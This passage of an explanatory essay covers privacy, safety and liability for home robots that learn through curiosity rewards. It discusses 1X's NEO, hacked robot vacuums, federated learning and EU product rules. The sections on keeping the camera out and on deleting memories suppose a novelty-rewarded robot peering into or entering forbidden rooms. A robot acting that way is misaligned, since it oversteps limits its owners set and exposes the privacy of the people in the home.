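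Neither the testers' consent nor the contracts kept the pictures private. The testers could decide whether to let the vacuum film, but they had no control over the people who later saw the pictures. A maker can reduce this risk by removing private images before anyone labels them, though the filtering software will miss some.

Later cases involved weak security. In 2024, ABC News in Australia reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through their speakers. In 2025, security researchers published a flaw in several Unitree robots that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of one robot and use it to attack others nearby. In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller had gained access to roughly 7,000 others, including their cameras.

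Unitree's G1 humanoid, one of the affected models, is already cleaning homes. Tau Robotics, a Californian start-up, uses modified G1s in San Francisco, and a person controls each robot remotely. It is unclear whether the modified robots still have the flaw.

None of these robots is known to have had a curiosity reward. A robot vacuum films from near the floor and can't open anything. A robot with arms and a novelty bonus could collect pictures from inside wardrobes and medicine cabinets, so the same security failure would expose much more.

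### What 1X promises about NEO

1X openly depends on household data to improve NEO. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," as quoted in Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). He calls this a "social contract" with the buyer.

1X's home robot NEO can collect a lot of data. Its order page, *NEO*, lists two wide-angle cameras of 8.85 megapixels each, four microphones, and a memory that retains information to personalise the owner's experience. The robot connects by 5G as well as Wi-Fi, so switching off the home router may not take it offline.

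The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), calls the employee who guides NEO in a remote session an "Expert". SMARTmania reports that even after booking a session, the owner must let the Expert in at the agreed time, by voice or phone, and that lights on the robot's head change colour while the Expert is connected. 1X says it can blur people in the Expert's view, but BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* points out that the Expert can also hear through the robot. Blurring people doesn't disguise their voices or make letters on the table unreadable.

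Accounts differ on the no-go areas. SMARTmania says NEO never enters them, so it can't clean a bathroom the owner has marked. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as places the robot may not enter under remote control. The difference matters for a curious robot because a rule that applied only to remote operators would leave it free to explore a marked bedroom by itself.

1X promises that owners can opt out of sharing data for training, and that it won't sell the data or use it to build a profile of the owner, according to the company's answers to common questions quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). But opting out doesn't keep all data at home. SMARTmania reports that NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, though the servers are not supposed to store it.

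The company's published legal documents are much less specific. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visits, contact details and payments, but doesn't mention recordings from the robot's cameras or microphones. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), customers who pay the $200 deposit agree to that policy but see the terms of sale only when they buy the robot. The terms of sale may contain the missing details, but a household should be able to read them before joining a waiting list.

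A notice written for a robot can be more precise. Cognite's *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice*, which covers a demonstration robot rather than a home one, lists video, sound and heat among the data collected. According to the notice, the system avoids keeping personal information by default, blurs faces in any records it must keep, and uses a Wi-Fi network that isn't connected to the internet. A home robot that needs remote help couldn't use such a network all the time, but it could follow the other two practices.

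Customers had probably not received NEO by October 2026. 1X took orders for 10,000 robots in five days, according to its *NEO Factory* (2026). SMARTmania reports that 1X gave the first production robots to its own employees to try at home and planned to deliver to some American customers by the end of the year. Market Business News likewise described the delivery dates in October as plans, not evidence of widespread use in homes. So nobody can yet say how well 1X will keep its promises about blurring, storage and no-go areas in ordinary families' homes.

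Tau Robotics cleans homes free in exchange for a full recording of every visit, and customers can't turn the cameras off, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*. The recordings may show unblurred faces, and Tau keeps them indefinitely and trains its models on them. ekriti.gr's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα* reports a price of $30 for a session of up to an hour, apparently from an earlier stage of the service. If Tau did drop that charge, it now gives up as much as $90 in fees for a three-hour visit. This suggests that recordings of ordinary homes are valuable, although the company may also want the publicity.

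People's attitudes are mixed. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about NEO learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 chose "Sounds awful and a total breach of privacy", 409 were unsure about the data but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome, and only 48 were happy for it to train there. The respondents chose to take part and none had to live with the robot, so the numbers are a rough guide at best.

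### Keeping the camera out

A no-go map prevents the robot from entering a room, but the robot may still see in. Suppose it stands in the hall, 1 metre from an open doorway that is 0.8 metres wide, and the bedroom is 4 metres deep. Then

visible width of the far wall = 0.8 × (1 + 4) / 1 = 4 metres

The robot can see the whole width of a typical bedroom wall without entering the room. If its bonus rewards new camera views, it has a reason to stand at the door and look in, even if the room is forbidden. The room earns no bonus only if the boundary applies to what the camera sees as well as where the robot goes.

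Software can work out which parts of each image show the forbidden room and blank them before the robot stores, sends or learns from them. This requires the robot to know where it is and which way it is facing. If its heading is off by 2 degrees, the calculated boundary is off by about 17 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres, so the blanked area needs a margin. A mirror in the hall can make this fail, because the reflected bedroom appears to be somewhere else. Closing the door blocks cameras more reliably, but the microphones may still pick up a conversation behind it.

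Designers could also remove the reward for private places by multiplying the bonus by a number *m*, set to 0 there and 1 elsewhere:

intrinsic reward = *m* × 1 / √*N*

With the effort penalty of 0.5 from the cupboard example, the robot's net reward for a first visit to the bedroom is then −0.5 instead of 0.5. But setting *m* to zero doesn't forbid anything, so the robot could still go in to fetch a jumper and read a letter on the way.

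Information from a private room can also increase the robot's rewards in other parts of the home. A robot that overhears someone there arranging to leave at six can better predict who will walk down the hall then, and a learning-progress signal would reward the improvement as if it had come from watching the hall. So the software has to keep private data out of the prediction model as well as the bonus.

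Maps work best for rooms, which stay in place. They work less well for temporary situations, such as a bank statement left on the kitchen table for an hour or someone crossing the landing in a towel. The robot would have to recognise these on sight, which means processing an image before determining that it is private. It could do this on board and immediately discard the result, or it could treat broad categories as private, such as all papers, screens and closed boxes. Broad categories protect more but leave the robot less to learn from. Standing permissions could then make exceptions for particular boxes.

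### What the robot needs to remember

On-device processing means running the robot's software on its own computer, so images don't have to leave the home. This greatly reduces the risk from careless contractors and leaks on the maker's servers. But the robot can still look around the home, and a thief or hacker could still get whatever it has stored. The owner may have the easiest access, since NEO's app lets the owner monitor and steer the robot from anywhere. A lodger or partner may not want to be watched that way.

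A counting bonus needs little memory. At 4 bytes each, counts for 10,000 places take up 40 kilobytes, while one uncompressed colour image from NEO's camera takes up about 27 megabytes. A designer could therefore store the counts and delete the images. The counts still show where the robot has been and may make it possible to infer when people are out, but they don't show what was in the drawer. Prediction-error curiosity is harder to make private, because the robot has to learn what things look like in order to predict them, and its model may retain some of those details.

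Deleting the robot's memories of the bedroom makes the room unfamiliar again, which restores the reward for looking. With a counting bonus, erasing the record of 25 visits raises the reward for the next visit from about 0.2 to 1. The robot would then look again, store more pictures and need to delete those too. Designers can avoid this by keeping the count when they delete the images, or by permanently setting the bonus for that room to zero.

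### Sending lessons instead of pictures

Federated learning is designed to let a fleet of robots learn from each other's experience without collecting their recordings. Each robot trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model's settings to a central computer. The computer averages the changes and sends the improved model to every robot.

The changes can still reveal what a robot saw. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each pixel *x* by a weight, adds a constant and compares the result with the correct answer. Training adjusts the settings in proportion to

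change for each weight = error × *x*

change for the constant = error

If two pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.9 and the error is 0.5, the changes are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.5. Anyone who sees these changes can divide the first two by the third to recover both pixels exactly. Large networks and updates based on many images make this much harder, but researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from the updates of real networks.

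Secure aggregation can help protect privacy by using cryptography so that the central computer sees only the sum of many robots' updates. Differential privacy can also help. It limits the size of each home's update and adds random noise, so that the shared model would look almost the same if any one home had not taken part. The setting ε determines how strong this protection is. At ε = 1, someone who was 50% sure that a home had contributed could become at most 73% sure by studying the model. Each further round of training weakens the protection unless the designer adds more noise.

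The noise also hides unusual lessons. Suppose each home can change the total by at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. One home with an odd latch contributes at most a tenth as much as the noise, so the fleet can't learn from it. If 100 homes have the same sticky drawer, their combined contribution can be ten times the noise, and the fleet can learn from it. Any fleet already has difficulty learning from a problem found in only one home, and the noise makes this harder.

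### Taking a home back out of a model

Deleting a recording doesn't delete what a model has learned from it. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that a model trained on someone's sensitive data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

The maker can always retrain the model without the data, but that takes a lot of computing time. Yang and colleagues needed roughly 770 processor-hours to adapt their world model and its scoring model to one task. If 1% of 10,000 owners asked for deletion in a year and each request led to a retraining of that size, the total would be 77,000 processor-hours. Handling requests in monthly batches would reduce the total to about 9,200, though some people would wait weeks.

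Another option is to divide the recordings into ten parts and train a separate model on each. Deleting a recording then requires retraining only one model, which takes about a tenth of the time, but each model learns from a tenth of the data and may perform worse. Quicker methods try to adjust a trained model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted data. Verifying that they have worked is difficult, especially for a model that may hold traces of a home in millions of settings.

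Regulators can require a company to delete models trained on users' data as well as the data itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A robot company in the same position could lose a model its whole fleet depends on, so it has a strong commercial reason to remove private images before training.

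### Guests, children and the law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to people who handle personal data for purely private or household purposes. This may exempt a robot's owner, but it doesn't exempt a manufacturer that receives recordings and trains on them. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that the household exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street, so an owner might not be exempt if the robot films the street through a window.

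Under the GDPR, a manufacturer that uses a home robot's recordings needs a legal basis for each person who appears in them. The buyer can consent for themselves but not for an adult guest. The company could instead claim a legitimate interest in improving its product, but it would have to weigh that against the guest's interests, and it must take particular care with children. It must also state its purpose and collect only the data that purpose requires. "Whatever is new to the robot" would be a weak description of the purpose or the data. The company could more easily defend recording ten attempts to open a particular drawer.

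American rules vary by state. TechRadar counted 20 states with data-privacy laws in April 2025. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects face scans, and Sony didn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because of that law. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, and a robot with four microphones could easily record a visiting friend who hasn't agreed.

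US federal law requires an online service to get a parent's permission before collecting data from a child under 13 if the service is aimed at children or the company running it knows the user is a child. Home robots are mostly aimed at adults, but a robot that remembers a child's name and birthday may give its maker that knowledge. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings for too long. Even if a parent's permission satisfies the law, a teenager can reasonably want the robot kept out of their bedroom.

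Police access is another risk. McGee warns that data people consider private may be subject to a subpoena or search warrant, and 1X's website policy allows the company to disclose information to the authorities. A good argument for keeping data on the robot is that the maker can't hand over recordings it never received, although the police could then seek the robot itself.

Keeping all the robot's data at home also leaves a gap in the GDPR's protection. If a robot looks through a guest's bag and the recording stays with the owner, the household exemption may apply and the maker may hold no data about the guest. A visitor could therefore have the fewest data-protection rights against the robot that explores most and sends least. Other laws may help, but suspending the robot's practice during visits would protect the guest more directly.

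## When is practice worth its risk, and who answers for damage?

Even if a household agreed to practice, kept every recording at home and felt at ease around the robot, the robot could still break a lamp. Small risks add up over many trials, as they did for the photograph album. If each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage over 150 trials is about 14%. A robot that practised 20 times a day would reach 150 trials in just over a week, and after five weeks it would more likely than not have broken something.

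This calculation assumes that the robot never improves, although improvement is the purpose of practice. Suppose instead the chance of a breakage starts at 1 in 100 per trial and halves every 50 trials. The robot should then break about 0.7 objects on average in total, however long it practices. Half of that risk comes in the first 50 trials, so somebody should watch those.

But a curious robot moves on from a skill it has practised to one it hasn't mastered, and the risk goes back up to 1 in 100. Learning ten such skills one after another would break about seven objects.

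### Three thousand trials without a breakage

A manufacturer that promises its robot breaks something in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials needs about 3,000 trials without a breakage to support that promise with 95% confidence, the same number as for catching a faulty update. A test that allows one breakage needs about 4,700 trials, and one that allows two needs about 6,300.

This test is impractical for a household. At 20 trials a day it would take 150 days, and a robot that breaks something once in 1,000 trials would break about three things in that time. A shorter run of 150 trials without an accident rules out only breakage rates above about 2%, though a family may well trust the robot by then.

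A good robot can also fail a test of 3,000 trials. One that breaks something only once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of breaking something during the test. A family would want injuries to be much rarer than breakages. Showing that a robot injures someone in fewer than one trial in a million takes about three million trials without an injury. The fleet of 96 robots described earlier, which together make 24 attempts a minute, would need almost three months of continuous work to complete that many.

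The number of test kitchens matters too. Suppose one home in 100 has a shelf that tips when the robot leans on it. If the manufacturer runs all 3,000 trials in one kitchen, there is a 1% chance that the kitchen has such a shelf. If it runs ten trials in each of 300 kitchens, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them does.

Any such test would go out of date as the robot learned at home, but the manufacturer can partly avoid this by testing limits that practice doesn't change, such as a speed cap or a rule that keeps the robot out of the nursery. This is a good reason to require enforced limits for any practice at home.

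### Who gains from a skill

Suppose a robot needs 150 trials to learn to open a sticky drawer, and the skill is worth €3 to the household. If each trial has a 0.001 chance of breaking something and the average breakage costs €80, the expected damage is 150 × 0.001 × €80, or €12. On these figures, the household should refuse to let the robot practice.

If practice in one home produces a skill that 100 homes can use without further practice, the skill is worth €300 in total, for the same €12 of damage. Practice is then worthwhile overall, even though it is a bad deal for the family that hosts it. Families that decide only for themselves will therefore allow too little of it. A manufacturer has a reason to allow too much if it profits from the skill and the family pays for the breakages.

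One remedy is for the manufacturer to pay. Out of the €300, it could replace whatever breaks, give the family €50 for its trouble, and still make a profit if it could charge the other homes for the skill. Paying for damage would also give it a reason to make practice safer.

Supporters of shared learning can reply that every family benefits from practice in other homes. Suppose 1,000 homes each host practice for one skill, and each skill is useful in a tenth of the homes. Every home then bears €12 of expected damage and receives about 100 useful skills worth €300. That seems fair as long as the homes share the practice evenly, but a novelty reward would lead to more practice in homes full of unfamiliar objects. A family with a house full of antiques might host the most practice despite having the most to lose.

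Paying for the damage is enough when a robot breaks a plate or lamp, but it doesn't justify risking an injury to someone who gains nothing from the robot's practice. Volunteers in medical research also often take risks for treatments that will mostly help other people. Research rules generally allow children to join a study that offers them no benefit only if the risk to them is very small. The same standard would suit practice that a manufacturer wants for the benefit of its fleet.

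### Six conditions and three cases

People who want to allow some practice at home can attach conditions to it. The proposals discussed so far suggest six:

- **Reversibility.** Somebody can restore everything the trial might change, even if it goes badly.
- **Low energy.** The robot moves slowly and gently, and nothing it might knock loose can hit anyone hard.
- **Informed consent.** Whoever would bear the harm knows the worst likely outcome and agrees.
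- **Supervision.** Somebody is watching who could step in soon enough to help.
- **A stop control.** Anyone present can halt the robot, and halting it leaves the room safe.
- **A log.** The robot records what it tried, how much force it used and what went wrong.

| Condition | Folding towels | Opening unfamiliar cupboards | Handling glass near a toddler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Yes | Yes for the door, no for a plate that falls out | No |
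| Low energy | Yes | Yes for the arm, no for falling contents | Broken glass cuts at any speed |
| Informed consent | Easy to get | Needed from each cupboard's owner | The child can't give it |
| Supervision | Useful at first | Needed for the first opening | Too slow |
| Stop control | Works | Works until something starts to fall | Can't stop a falling glass |
| Log | Simple | Should leave out the contents | Helps only afterwards |

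Folding towels passes easily. There is hardly anything to break on a cleared bed, so the damage rate should be well below 1 in 1,000, and a badly folded towel does no harm. After a few supervised sessions, the robot could practise folding in an empty home.

Cupboards are harder because limiting the robot's energy doesn't limit the energy of whatever falls out. An arm with 4 kg of moving mass has 0.125 joules of kinetic energy at 0.25 metres a second. A half-kilogram plate that falls 1.5 metres lands with about 7 joules, nearly 60 times as much. The owner should open each cupboard first, check what is leaning against the door and decide whether the robot may look inside. If so, the robot can reasonably practise alone with that door until someone restacks the shelves.

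The robot shouldn't practise with glass near a toddler. A glass falls from a worktop 0.9 metres high in 0.43 seconds, and a toddler running at 2 metres a second covers 0.86 metres in that time. Even if an adult pressed the stop button, the falling glass would still land. Good consent forms and a detailed log don't make up for this, so a designer should require every condition to be met rather than add them up into a score. The robot could practise with a plastic cup instead, or use glass while the child is out if an adult checks the floor for splinters afterwards.

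### European rules for machines that change

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess risks before sale, including those they can foresee from a machine's "self-evolving behaviour". The maker of a curious robot would therefore have to consider what the robot may learn to do, as well as what it can do on delivery.

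The regulation also comes close to requiring the second view. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its user may change them in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must also stay within "its defined task and movement space". A manufacturer could define a task as practising with the kitchen drawers, but "explore the home" would be too vague to define much. The regulation doesn't specify how precise the definition has to be.

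Several of the six conditions appear in it too. The machine needs a stop control that overrides the start control, and usually an emergency stop as well. Where relevant, it must tell operators what it is going to do and why. Operators are the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so a visitor might not count. The manufacturer must also prevent hazards from objects that the machine drops, which is difficult when a robot is still learning to hold things. These requirements apply only where the hazard exists, so a soft toy should be acceptable for practice, but a wine glass may not be.

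An outside body must assess self-evolving safety components that rely on machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A safety filter that keeps learning in the home would need this assessment, but a robot whose curiosity changes its behaviour only within a fixed speed cap might not. This gives manufacturers a sensible incentive to keep learning out of the part of the robot that protects people.

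Under European Union rules, only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan can count as a "substantial modification", so planned learning does not. The rule is less clear when a planned learning process produces an unplanned habit.

More basically, it is unclear whether the regulation covers home robots. It excludes household appliances that come under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. A humanoid that folds laundry might count as a household appliance, but the regulation doesn't settle this.

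### Where the AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some that protect people from machines. These requirements were going to apply directly to machinery until an amendment called the Digital Omnibus changed the plan in July 2026. The EU will instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which are especially important for a robot that changes while in people's homes.

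The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, adds that the regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in the meantime, although no harmonised standards for AI in machinery are available yet. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change for removing machinery from the Act's strict rules. The article is about factories, but households also have reason to care how much of the protection remains after the change.

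If a home robot counts as an appliance rather than machinery, the AI Act may still apply to it directly through the rules for radio equipment. The high-risk requirements for AI in such products start on 2 August 2028. They would apply only if the AI were a safety component or the product itself, and the law required an outside assessment. The new definition of a safety component includes parts whose malfunction endangers people or property. A curiosity policy might fit this definition even though it doesn't protect anybody, because its malfunction could hurt a child or break a window.

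### Standards for robots in homes

Manufacturers often use technical standards to show that they meet the law. The main standard for robots that help people is ISO 13482, which is voluntary. The current edition (ISO, 2014) deals mainly with harm to people but also covers harm to pets and property "where appropriate". The risk assessment should cover incorrect decisions by the robot, according to BSI, the British standards body, but the standard leaves out ethical issues.

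ISO's draft revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has sections on autonomous decisions, mental stress and data privacy. In it, ISO also tells manufacturers to check whether standard figures, such as those for how fast people approach a machine, suit children and elderly people. But the draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions pets or property, which would be a step backwards for anyone worried about that kind of damage. In June 2026, ISO listed the final draft as still in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained current.

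A second standard, IEC 63682, is specific to household robots. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German edition of the draft, places it in the same family as the safety standards for kitchen appliances. Public comments in Germany closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN. The draft revision of ISO 13482 includes an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation. The standards bodies therefore seem to be preparing for home robots to count as either appliances or machines.

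### Paying for what the robot breaks

If a robot causes damage in the EU, the household may be able to claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Two identical robots that reached the market in November 2026 and January 2027 would therefore come under different rules, even if both learned the same bad habit in 2028.

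The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. So a manufacturer that can update a robot would probably be liable for a dangerous habit the robot learned at home. The directive doesn't state whether a policy the robot has changed by itself still counts as the manufacturer's software, so courts will have to decide.

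Courts will also have to decide whether an ordinary practice accident reveals a defect. Suppose a manufacturer discloses that its robot breaks something once in 1,000 trials, and the robot breaks things at that rate. The manufacturer could argue that nobody was entitled to expect better, and the family could reply that people are entitled to expect a robot not to break their things for practice. The family's case would be stronger if the robot had left its defined task and movement space and hurt somebody. Courts presume a defect when a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

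A manufacturer can't avoid this liability by having the owner accept the risk of practice in the app, because the European Union forbids contract terms that limit it towards an injured person. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. But if a parent carelessly lets the robot practise with glass and a toddler gets hurt, the parent's mistake doesn't seem to reduce the child's claim. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the compensation from the parent.

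The directive covers injuries, medically recognised psychological harm and most damage to private property, including a lodger's or guest's. It doesn't cover damage to the robot itself. If the robot breaks the father's mug, its owner can claim what the mug was worth, but can claim for its sentimental value only if national law allows it. A child who is afraid of the kitchen for a month but has no medically recognised condition would get nothing under the directive.

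A court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. But the record that would explain an accident could be gone before the family sues. The family has three years to bring a claim, counted from when it knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable a record of safety decisions for only one year, and only to show authorities that the machine complies. A log for home practice should therefore last at least as long as the right to claim.

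The manufacturer also isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the robot. This defence could protect it from claims over a truly surprising habit in a curious robot. Countries may remove the defence under certain conditions, so the manufacturer's liability could depend on where the family lives.

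The United States has no direct equivalent of the EU's rules on self-evolving machines. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve most household products before sale, but companies must promptly report serious hazards to it, and it can seek recalls. Compensation depends mainly on state law, and traditionally on whether the defect existed when the product left the manufacturer. That test is easier to apply to a cracked ladder than to a robot that learned to yank drawers in its third month of use. An injured person could argue that the manufacturer was wrong to sell a robot that could learn such a habit, or that it should have warned buyers. The result would probably vary by state.
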